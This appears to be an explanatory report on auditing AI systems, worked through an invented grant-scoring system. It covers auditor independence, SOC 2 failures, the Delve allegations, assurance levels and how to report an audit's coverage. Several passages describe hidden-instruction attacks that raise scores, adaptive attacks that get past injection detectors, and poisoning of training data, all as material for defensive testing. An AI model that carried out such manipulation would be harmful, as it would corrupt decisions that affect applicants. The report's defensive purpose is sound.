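| Federal Information Security Modernization Act (US) | Federal agencies | A security programme for the agency's information systems | Yes, each year, with tests on a sample of systems |
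| California's privacy regulations | Businesses whose handling of personal data creates significant risk | A yearly cybersecurity audit, with the first reports due from 2028 to 2030 | Yes, but the auditor may be an employee |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Employers and agencies that use automated hiring tools | A bias audit no more than a year old | Yes, but the audit concerns bias, not security |

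Grant applications contain names, career histories and often salaries, so the GDPR will usually apply to an EU agency even though Article 15 doesn't. A US federal agency's yearly evaluation is independent, because an inspector general or an outside auditor carries it out. But the evaluators test only a sample of systems, and they could easily choose the payroll system over a new tool for screening grant applicants. The California regulations would not bind a public agency directly, though they might bind the company that supplies its software.

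### Duties on developers of the most capable models

Governments have placed separate duties on the companies that train the most capable models. In the EU, these developers must protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they secure their unreleased models and how they use outside assessors. Legislators removed a requirement for yearly outside audits before passing the law. An agency can comply with every rule on deployed systems while renting a model from a developer that has breached one of these duties, or vice versa.

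In the White House accord of September 2026, developers made voluntary commitments, initially without deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted deadlines in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

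The companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards, so a company could be tempted to ask its new auditor to help write them. The auditor would then be judging its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, mainly objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and an independent review of the assessors' work.

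Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells such audits, as a note above the article discloses. She also praises the AICPA and AIUC product, and Schellman was the first firm AIUC authorised. Whatever her motives, anyone can check her criticism by reading the accord to see whether it defines an auditor. Her remedies should be treated with more caution. Minimum qualifications would keep out incompetent assessors, but they could also keep out university researchers and small specialist firms that compete with Schellman. She does argue that the requirements should be affordable for smaller developers.

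An audit under the accord would tell a grant agency little about its own system. The auditor might examine how OpenAI tests a model before release, but would have no reason to inspect the agency's intake software or read its rubric.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who works for one of its clients published a long accusation, based on a leaked spreadsheet, leaked reports and the experiences of several clients.

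deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that Delve gave clients invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The writer also alleges that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and that audit firms signed the reports without real checks. The leaked documents supposedly show that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports shared the same text, and that 259 Type 2 reports all listed no security incidents. The writer's own company could publish a web page of security measures before it had done any of the work, and the page included a data recovery exercise that it never carried out.

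Delve denied the accusations. It said that it does not issue reports, that independent licensed auditors alone write the final reports and opinions, and that its pre-filled documents are templates like those of its competitors. According to deepdelver, Delve also told clients that jealous competitors were trying to discredit it.

The figure of 493 is less conclusive than it looks, because SOC 2 reports contain much standard wording, and two genuine reports from the same accountant will share whole paragraphs. The similarity would be damaging if it extended to the parts that should differ, such as the description of the system, the risks, the sample sizes and the test results.

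The strength of the second figure as evidence depends on how often such companies have incidents worth reporting. A SOC 2 report has to describe only serious incidents, such as those caused by a failed control. If each company had a 5% chance of one during its audit period, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. If each had a 1% chance, which could be realistic for small start-ups and short periods, it would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. The absence of incidents therefore supports the allegation but does not prove it.

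A low price is perhaps the easiest warning sign for a buyer to check. deepdelver describes an opening offer of $15,000 for SOC 2 that fell to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the full $6,000 had paid for the penetration test, that would be $30 an hour, and skilled testers charge several times as much.

These are still one side's allegations, which the company denies, and only a regulator or a court could make an official finding. But an agency can examine a certificate that a supplier obtained through Delve without waiting for that finding. It can ask the auditor which tests the auditor designed and which evidence the auditor collected directly.

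### What the AICPA told peer reviewers

US accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must undergo peer review, in which accountants from outside the firm inspect some of its work, normally every three years. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance that the AICPA issued to these reviewers in May 2026. The guidance addresses the kind of conduct that deepdelver alleges, but it does not name Delve and is not a finding about the company.

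The AICPA warned that some firms rely too heavily on outside SOC 2 platforms. It told reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. They should also ask how the firm uses such platforms, whether its timetables are reasonable, and whether it adapts its work to each client. If something looks wrong, reviewers may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners. They then compare the reports with each other and with those from earlier years.

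The work is "nonconforming", meaning it does not meet professional standards, if the firm used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures across clients because it did not respond to each client's risks. The firm may then have to revise its quality management or pay an outsider to review completed engagements. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews early and help them choose which engagements to examine.

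Comparing five reports works well for catching a firm that copies nearly everything, but much less well for catching occasional copying, because a reviewer needs at least two copies in the sample to notice that they match. If a firm issues hundreds of reports, a random sample of five will almost certainly include at least two copies when 90% of the reports are copied, but has only about an 8% chance of doing so when 10% are.

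Peer review also comes after clients have received their reports and shown them to customers, but a buyer can assess an auditor sooner. The Journal of Accountancy advises clients to look at a firm's size, capacity and peer review results, and to ask how it chooses its samples and maintains its independence. A report deserves suspicion if the auditor mostly asked employees whether the controls worked and accepted their answers.

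A grant agency usually receives a SOC 2 report from a supplier and has no part in choosing the accountant, but it can ask the same questions. It can also compare the report's system description with the service it is buying. If the supplier sells a tool that reads PDFs and the description does not mention file uploads, the accountant probably examined something else.

### Payment

The organisation under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who writes a harsh report or insists on taking the time the work needs may lose next year's contract. The Journal of Accountancy quotes accountants who describe intense pressure on fees from firms that promise fast, cheap SOC 2 reports.

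Referrals can make an audit firm more dependent on a software vendor than on any single client. Suppose a vendor sends the firm 100 clients a year, each paying £5,000. The firm can afford to lose one unhappy client, but if it fails too many of them, the vendor may send the next 100 elsewhere, and the firm would lose £500,000 in fees. The clients' contracts with the firm would not reveal this dependence, so the agency has to ask who introduced the supplier to its auditor.

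There is good evidence from pollution control that changing how auditors are paid can make them more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

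The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Security is also harder to recheck than smoke, because a second tester may find different flaws by chance. A rough substitute for rechecking would be to plant a few known flaws in the test system and see whether the auditor finds them. Several grant agencies could adopt the rest of the scheme by paying into a common fund that assigns an auditor to each of them. An agency acting alone can fix the fee in advance and have its board, rather than the head of the grant programme, appoint the auditor for several years.

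### Prior consulting

A firm that designed a control has a reason not to find fault with it. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who helped build the safety controls under review, and argues that assessors should disclose such relationships before they start. Disclosure lets readers give the assessor's conclusions less weight, but it doesn't improve those conclusions. For a grant system, it would be safer to exclude from the audit any firm that has recently advised on the intake software, the rubric or the choice of model.

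New York City's law on hiring tools goes further than disclosure by defining when an auditor is independent. Auditors don't qualify if they have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or if they currently work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The White House accord could have included a similar definition.

A strict independence rule can exclude the people who understand a new kind of system best, because they have often worked on one. For example, the only three firms able to test an agency's model might all have advised the model's supplier. The agency could then hire one of them to run the technical tests and ask someone without such ties to choose the tests and review the results.

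### Restricted access

Even an honest, well-paid auditor can miss a problem if the company being audited restricts access. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* observes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check whether their software is reliable, secure and free of harmful bias. Developers have some good reasons for this, since any copy of a model or rubric given to an auditor could be stolen. But a company that decides what the auditor may see can also steer the auditor away from anything it doesn't want examined.

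The agency has the most power to prevent this before it signs a contract. It can demand a test copy of the system, permission for hostile submissions, access to the logs and the edit history of the reference store, and advance notice of model updates. After the purchase, the supplier has little reason to agree to any of these. Secure rooms and supervised access can reduce the risk of theft without denying access completely.

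Public auditors can have stronger powers to demand evidence, which is one reason Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part in safety-critical evaluations. But a public body's review can still fail, as the ombudsman's review of Robodebt did, even though the ombudsman did not depend on the department for fees.

### Control over publication

A company that can decide whether to publish an audit can keep commissioning audits until it gets one it likes. Suppose a system has a serious flaw, and each competent auditor has a 20% chance of missing it. If the company commissions five independent audits, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The company can publish an audit that missed the flaw and keep the others secret, even though every auditor worked honestly.

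This is hard for outsiders to notice because the usual SOC 2 report is restricted to readers with enough knowledge of the system and the service. A rejected applicant may therefore see a SOC 2 badge on the supplier's website but not the report.

An agency may be tempted to bury an unwelcome audit, as medical researchers may be with an unwelcome trial. Trial registers make this harder for researchers, and an agency could similarly announce each audit before it begins, naming the auditor, the scope and the date by which a summary will appear. If no summary appears by then, applicants and journalists will know what to ask for.

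The auditor should have a contractual right to correct the agency publicly if it misrepresents the findings. The agency should still have time, perhaps 90 days, to repair serious flaws before attackers can read about them. It should be able to correct factual errors in a draft but not negotiate the conclusions, and the auditor should record every change the agency requests.

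## Writing an audit report whose coverage can be checked

An honest auditor with full access can still write a report that nobody outside the agency can use. A rejected applicant may want to know whether anyone tested the trick that a rival might have used, and a board member needs to know whether the agency has fixed a flaw or only promised to. Neither can find out unless the auditor includes it in the report.

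### Twelve fields and the mistakes they prevent

The examples in this table come from an invented audit of the grant-scoring system.

| Field | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version and dates | Release 4.2, tested 7–25 September 2026 | Applying the result to a later release |
| Components | Intake software, rubric and prompt, model, score records, panel's screen | Assuming that the auditor examined the whole product |
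| Attackers | Applicants, agency staff, outside criminals | Treating a test by outsiders as evidence about insiders |
| Access | Source code for the intake software, queries only for the model | Mistaking a supplier's statement for something the auditor saw |
| Methods and effort | Two testers, 30 working days, 60 hidden-instruction attacks | Mistaking a weak test for a strong defence |
| Criteria | No attack lifts a proposal above the funding line | Trusting a mark out of ten without knowing what earns it |
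| Findings, severity and repairs | Serious: a former panel member could change scores. Repaired 28 September, retested 2 October | Believing that a promised repair has happened |
| Failed and abandoned tests | Backup test stopped when the spare server broke down | Counting a test that never ran as a clean result |
| Exclusions, with reasons | The provider's training data, because the contract gives no access | Assuming that anything the report omits is safe |
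| Validity conditions | Same model, rubric and permissions; ends 1 March 2027 | Relying on the conclusion after the system has changed |
| Auditor's interests | Fixed fee, no other work for the agency or its suppliers | Overlooking that a firm checked its own work |
| Conclusion | What the evidence supports for these attackers and components | Turning separate results into a claim that the system is secure |

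The first field should include more than the model's version number, because the instructions and filters around the model can change separately. Brundage and colleagues warn against assuming that a test copy matches the live system, so auditors should compare the settings of the two and report any differences.

A "failed test" may mean that a hidden instruction reached the model and had no effect, or that the testers' script crashed before sending it. The auditor should state which happened, because a crashed script provides no evidence about the defence. Abandoned tests are easier to spot if the auditor registers the planned tests before starting, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for other reasons too. The auditor should then explain why any planned test is missing from the results.

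Reasons for exclusions matter most when a supplier has refused access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion from a refusal without adequate justification. For example, if a supplier won't show the edit history of the grant system's reference store, the auditor should report that somebody may have edited the store improperly, because only listing it as out of scope would favor the supplier.

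### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants show how much work supports a conclusion by stating its level of assurance. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for checking information other than past financial accounts, distinguishes two levels.

For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, though not zero, and then gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the accountant accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a significant error. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), explains that limited assurance usually involves fewer tests or smaller samples.

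The wording of the conclusion shows which kind of work the accountant did. In the earlier example of 40 departed reviewers, an auditor who sampled ten accounts could easily miss the four that the agency closed late, and then truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention to suggest late closures. Only an auditor who had compared the dates for all 40 and found no problem should write, "In our opinion, the agency closed the accounts on time."

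Readers can easily mistake the first sentence for the second. ICAEW adds that the amount of work behind limited assurance can vary widely, since the assurance only has to be meaningful and lower than reasonable assurance. ICAEW therefore advises accountants to describe the work in plain English.

Limited work is also riskier for a new kind of system. When accountants review a company's half-year figures, they can rely mostly on questions and comparisons because they already know the company from its yearly audit. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee has calculated on a spreadsheet, which may have no reliable history for comparison. An agency's first grant-scoring system is much more like the carbon footprint. An auditor who only interviews staff and looks for odd patterns in the scores may have no way to tell what a normal pattern looks like.

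IAASB also requires an accountant to decline to give a conclusion, or to withdraw where the law allows, if the evidence won't support even limited assurance and a conclusion with stated reservations would not be enough. The contract should give a security auditor who has seen too little the same option. Otherwise the agency may press for a weak conclusion and publish it as a good one.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

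Brundage and colleagues propose a longer scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The levels differ mainly in what the auditor can see and how much the auditor must rely on the company's own claims.

| Level | Time and access | Reliance on the company's word | Example of a conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a system, and a few internal documents | Heavy | Three weeks of queries produced no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks |
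| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more. Some access to the system's internals, sample logs, incident records and staff interviews | Moderate. The auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access, with authority to examine anything | Low. The auditor assumes that the monitoring works | Records of computing power show no hidden training run above an agreed size |
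| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several separate teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Almost none | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

An AAL-1 audit can find glaring problems but not a gap between what the company's documents describe and what its staff do. An AAL-2 audit can find such gaps in the areas the auditor samples. A determined company could still hide a whole system from an AAL-2 auditor, which is why the higher levels include so much monitoring.

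In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the levels above.

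The word "limited" could cause confusion here. Brundage and colleagues drew on accounting, but they acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. A supplier that advertises "limited assurance" should therefore say which scale it is using.

### Using the levels for a deployed system

Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for companies that develop the most advanced AI, and a high level indicates confidence in the whole company. Much of the evidence concerns things a grant agency doesn't have, such as secret training runs. Even AAL-1 would probably cost more than a small agency could spend on checking one tool.

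The most useful idea to carry over is that a report should show whose word each conclusion depends on. Giving the whole grant system a single level would hide this. The agency can give its auditor the intake software's source code, every log and the names of all its staff, while the company that rents out the model may only let the auditor query it. The auditor might then have excellent evidence that applicants can't change a stored score, but only a letter from the provider about how it protected its training data. Rating each component separately would show readers this difference.

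AAL-2 auditors also verify that the system they test is the one in use. An agency can adopt this practice at little cost, and remote attestation makes part of it easier.

Attestation could also give a supplier an excuse to exaggerate its level of assurance. The description of AAL-4, the highest level, includes hardware checks, so a supplier whose model runs in an attested enclave might advertise that level. But the enclave provides only part of the evidence for AAL-4, which also requires separate audit teams, surprise inspections and attempts to defeat the checks.

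The levels also leave out some questions about a deployed system, such as whether panels make better decisions with the scores than without them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both the process of building and deploying a system and the outcomes it produces. If the agency also commissions work on outcomes, the report should give those results their own section.

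### What published evaluations leave out

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of information to accompany any evaluation of an AI model. They drew it from 25 earlier papers and refined it after interviewing experts. An audit card covers six subjects:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what would make the result obsolete
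- how they did it and how readers should interpret the scores
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how somebody chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors.

Throughout the card, the auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published by developers and outside organisations between 2023 and 2025. For each subject, a report received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. They also checked whether 21 laws, guidelines and company policies required or recommended that evaluators report on each subject.

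| Subject | Average score of the 20 reports (out of 2) | Frameworks that ask for it (out of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | 0.75 | 11 |
| What | 1.25 | 15 |
| How | 1.15 | 13 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 2 |
| Choice, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 | 8 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 | 16 |

The reports were weakest on how thoroughly the auditors could investigate and whether they had an incentive not to. Only seven of the 20 described access and resources at all. Three mentioned selection, payment or conflicts of interest, but usually for the people hired as a human comparison group rather than for the auditors. None stated what would make its results obsolete.

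The scores are coarse, and they measure disclosure rather than quality. An auditor who openly explained that nobody had reviewed the work could earn full marks for review. The survey of frameworks is also out of date, since it included a US executive order that had already been repealed and a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. More guidance has appeared since, including the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which ten AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science produced for outside evaluators.

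An audit card needs a few additions to suit a grant system. Staufer and colleagues wrote it for evaluations of models, so it has no place to record whether the agency has repaired each flaw and somebody has retested it. Its questions about threats and excluded components are useful, but only the coverage table shows which attacker the testers tried against which component. Staufer and colleagues also warn that filling in a card takes time that auditors are already short of. An agency can reduce that time by asking for the information as the work proceeds, when the testers still remember why they dropped a test.

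### ASCEND's "comprehensive enterprise audit"

ASCEND is software that enforces policy on AI agents. For example, it can stop an agent from deleting customer records until a manager approves. ASCEND's *Enterprise Audit Summary* describes a "comprehensive enterprise audit" of the platform by "6 specialized parallel audit agents".

The page is the vendor's own. OW-KAI Technologies' *Introduction to ASCEND* (2026), on the same documentation site, lists OW-KAI as the publisher and the product's engineering team as the author. The ASCEND page on PyPI also describes the software as an OW-KAI product. Companies should check their own software, and often do, but a buyer who reads only the summary could easily mistake the audit for an outsider's work.

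Comparing the summary with the twelve fields shows how little of the audit a reader can check.

| Field | What the summary provides | What a buyer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Version and dates | Version numbers for the add-on packages, and a document number containing "2024" | The platform's version and the dates of the audit |
| Components | Long lists, with counts | Which parts the agents tested and which they only counted |
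| Attackers | Nothing | Whether anyone played a dishonest employee, a customer or an outsider |
| Access | Nothing | Whether the agents saw the source code, the settings or the live system |
| Methods and effort | Six agents working in parallel, and 1,252 passing unit tests | What the agents did, and for how long |
| Criteria | Marks out of ten | What earns each mark |
| Findings and repairs | Risk ratings and a list of improvements | The flaws behind them, and whether anyone has repaired them |
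| Failed and abandoned tests | Three test files awaiting repair | What those files were meant to test |
| Exclusions | Nothing | What the agents left out, and why |
| Validity conditions | Advice to repeat the work after significant changes | Which changes count as significant |
| Auditor's interests | Nothing | Who ran the agents and checked their output |
| Conclusion | "Excellent (9.5/10)" for security architecture | Which attacks the platform resists |

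The agents are presumably AI programs, though this isn't stated in the summary. AI can be very good at finding flaws, so its use doesn't discredit the result. A reader would need to know which model the agents used, what instructions they had, and whether a person confirmed their findings. If all six agents used the same model, they may have missed the same flaws.

Most of the figures measure size. The summary lists 77 services and more than 80 database tables, but neither number shows whether an attacker could get in. Some counts are also inconsistent. The summary reports 64 route files in eight categories but lists seven categories with 46 files. It describes 13 security layers as verified but gives ratings for only nine.

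ASCEND's *Compliance Overview* lists 12 layers, but ASCEND's architecture page has 13 in its title and 12 in its text. The company may have added a layer without updating every page, since the PyPI page refers to a feature for controlling tool servers as "Layer 13".

The number of tests varies as well. ASCEND's *Enterprise Production Readiness Certification* (2024) gives both 1,252 and 951, and ASCEND's *Test Coverage Matrix* gives 514. These could be counts from different dates. A unit test only checks whether a small piece of code does what its programmer expected. The matrix records that "prompt injection detection" passed, but not which injections the programmers tried or whether anyone revised the ones that failed. According to the compliance page, the defence detects 20 patterns. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past more elaborate detectors, so a pass on a fixed list of injections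 would not be reassuring.

A buyer would also struggle to tell whether the company has a SOC 2 report. ASCEND's *Compliance Framework Status* puts SOC 2 readiness at 90% and warns that readiness is not certification. The compliance overview describes the product as "audit-ready", while OW-KAI Technologies' *SOC 2 Compliance* (2026) claims that the company "maintains SOC 2 Type II certification". All three statements could have been true at different times. The buyer should ask for the accountant's report, which would settle the question.

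To its credit, OW-KAI discloses some of the limits of its audit. The summary describes its results as "point-in-time" and lists a penetration test by an outside firm among its most urgent recommendations, although the compliance status page schedules that test for 30 to 60 days later. The certification is conditional and had an end date of 22 June 2025. It also excludes customised and self-hosted versions, which customers have to validate themselves.

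These pages support a much narrower claim than "comprehensive". OW-KAI inventoried its platform, ran automated tests on many of its parts, and concluded that an outsider should try to break in. This doesn't show whether ASCEND is secure or insecure, because a company with excellent security or one with serious flaws could have written the same summary.

### A more precise claim for the grant system

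Suppose the agency's press officer wants to announce that "a comprehensive security audit found our grant-scoring system secure". The announcement refers to the audit from the table of fields. That audit and all its figures are invented.

The testers developed each of 60 hidden-instruction attacks separately, revised it up to 20 times, and tried it on five proposals. None raised a proposal above the funding line. The press officer might therefore suggest the more specific announcement "None of 300 hostile applications got funded."

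That sentence is accurate but misleading in two ways. The 300 applications contained only 60 different attacks, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 5% instead of 1%. More seriously, all five proposals had originally scored at least eight points below the funding line. Nine of the attacks added between three and six points, which was too little to lift those proposals to the line but would be enough for a proposal that had missed it by two.

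A claim that a reader could check would be longer and less flattering:

> In September 2026, two outside testers who knew the rubric and the defences spent 30 working days trying to manipulate release 4.2 of the agency's grant-scoring system. None of their 60 hidden-instruction attacks won funding for a proposal that had missed the funding line by eight points or more. Nine added three to six points, enough to fund a proposal just below the line, and the agency has not yet fixed this weakness. The testers also found that a former panel member's account could still change scores. The agency closed it, and the testers confirmed the fix. They did not examine the model provider's training data or whether the panel would notice a wrong score.

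Unlike a statement that a system is "secure", the central claim can be refuted. Another tester would only have to raise one of those weak proposals above the line, using the same access and effort.

### A one-page public summary

The full report would contain the attack texts, the logs and the reasoning behind each rating. Applicants need something shorter. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company publish a summary and that the auditor confirm it is fair, which makes it harder for the company to drop the bad news. For the invented audit, the summary might look like this:

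| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the testers examine? | The software that receives applications, the scoring instructions, the model's responses, the score records and the panel's website, all in release 4.2. They used a copy and confirmed that its settings matched the live system. |
| Whom did they imitate? | An applicant, a member of staff and an outside criminal. |
| How hard did they try? | Two people spent 30 working days on the tests between 7 and 25 September 2026. They knew how the defences worked. |
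| What did they find? | A former panel member could still change scores (serious, repaired and retested). Hidden instructions could add three to six points (serious, not yet repaired). They also found four minor flaws, three of which the agency has repaired. |
| What does this mean for applicants? | A cheat could overtake an honest applicant near the funding line. Until the agency repairs the flaw, two members of staff will check every application within six points of the line for hidden instructions. |
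| What did they leave out? | The provider's training data, because the contract gives no access. The panel's response to wrong scores, which the agency will test in January 2027. The accuracy, fairness and lawfulness of the scores, which need other specialists. One more exclusion, which the agency will publish by 1 March 2027 because it could help an attacker now. |
| Which test did they abandon? | Restoring the system from a backup, because the spare server broke down. |
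| How long does the result last? | Until 1 March 2027, or until the agency changes the model, the rubric, the reference passages or anyone's permissions. |
| Who chose and paid them? | The agency's board chose the firm and paid a fixed fee of £38,000. The firm does no other work for the agency or its suppliers. |
| Who checked this summary? | The lead tester, who confirmed that it fairly reflects the full report. |

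A security firm is more likely to omit the row about applicants than any other, since its report usually goes to technical staff. The agency should write that row itself and ask the auditor to check it.

### Could published exclusions help attackers?

A dishonest applicant could learn from the summary that hidden instructions can still add points, and that the testers never examined the provider's training data. An agency could reasonably worry that publishing the summary would help people exploit its weaknesses.

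Whether a detail is safe to publish depends on how much work it would save an attacker. An attacker who learns that nobody examined the training data still has to find a way to poison it, while one who learns that the intake software never checks for altered fonts already has a method to try. The agency can publish the first detail immediately and withhold the second while it repairs the software, up to a deadline fixed in the contract. For the same reason, the summary gives the effect of the nine successful attacks but not their wording.

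The agency should still tell readers that it has withheld something, as the invented summary does with its unnamed exclusion. Otherwise they will assume the list is complete. The board should see everything, and Brundage and colleagues would also give the full report to regulators in some cases. They suggest arbitration if the agency and the auditor disagree about what to remove.

Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because staff and suppliers often know about the gaps already. It mainly hides them from honest applicants and from researchers who might help. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends as much transparency as possible by default, so that others can judge an evaluation's quality and limits.

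### Will anyone read the caveats?

Many readers will look only for the word "passed". Two experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports at a high level, partly because they lack time and technical knowledge. A report with twelve carefully completed fields may influence them no more than a badge would.

Part of the problem is that auditors write too many caveats that apply to every audit. Even the short list of limitations that UMass Chan Medical School publishes for an assessment of an AI system in medical education mixes general caveats with specific ones. The caveat that the 25 test scenarios do not represent every situation that could arise is specific to this assessment, but the caveat that the assessment does not assure future performance applies to all assessments. An auditor can put the two or three exclusions most likely to change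 a reader's decision at the front of the report and move the general warnings to the back.

Stating the limits in the main claim also helps. If the agency writes "The system is secure, subject to the limitations in Appendix C", a journalist can quote only the first four words. "Nine attacks added three to six points" is much harder to shorten into something reassuring. The contract can also require the agency to use the auditor's wording in any announcement.

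Some readers will still misunderstand the summary, and the agency can find out how many before it publishes. It could give the summary to ten past applicants and ask whether the testers checked that the scores were fair. If six say yes, the agency should move the statement that fairness was not tested to the top of the page and try again with ten other people.
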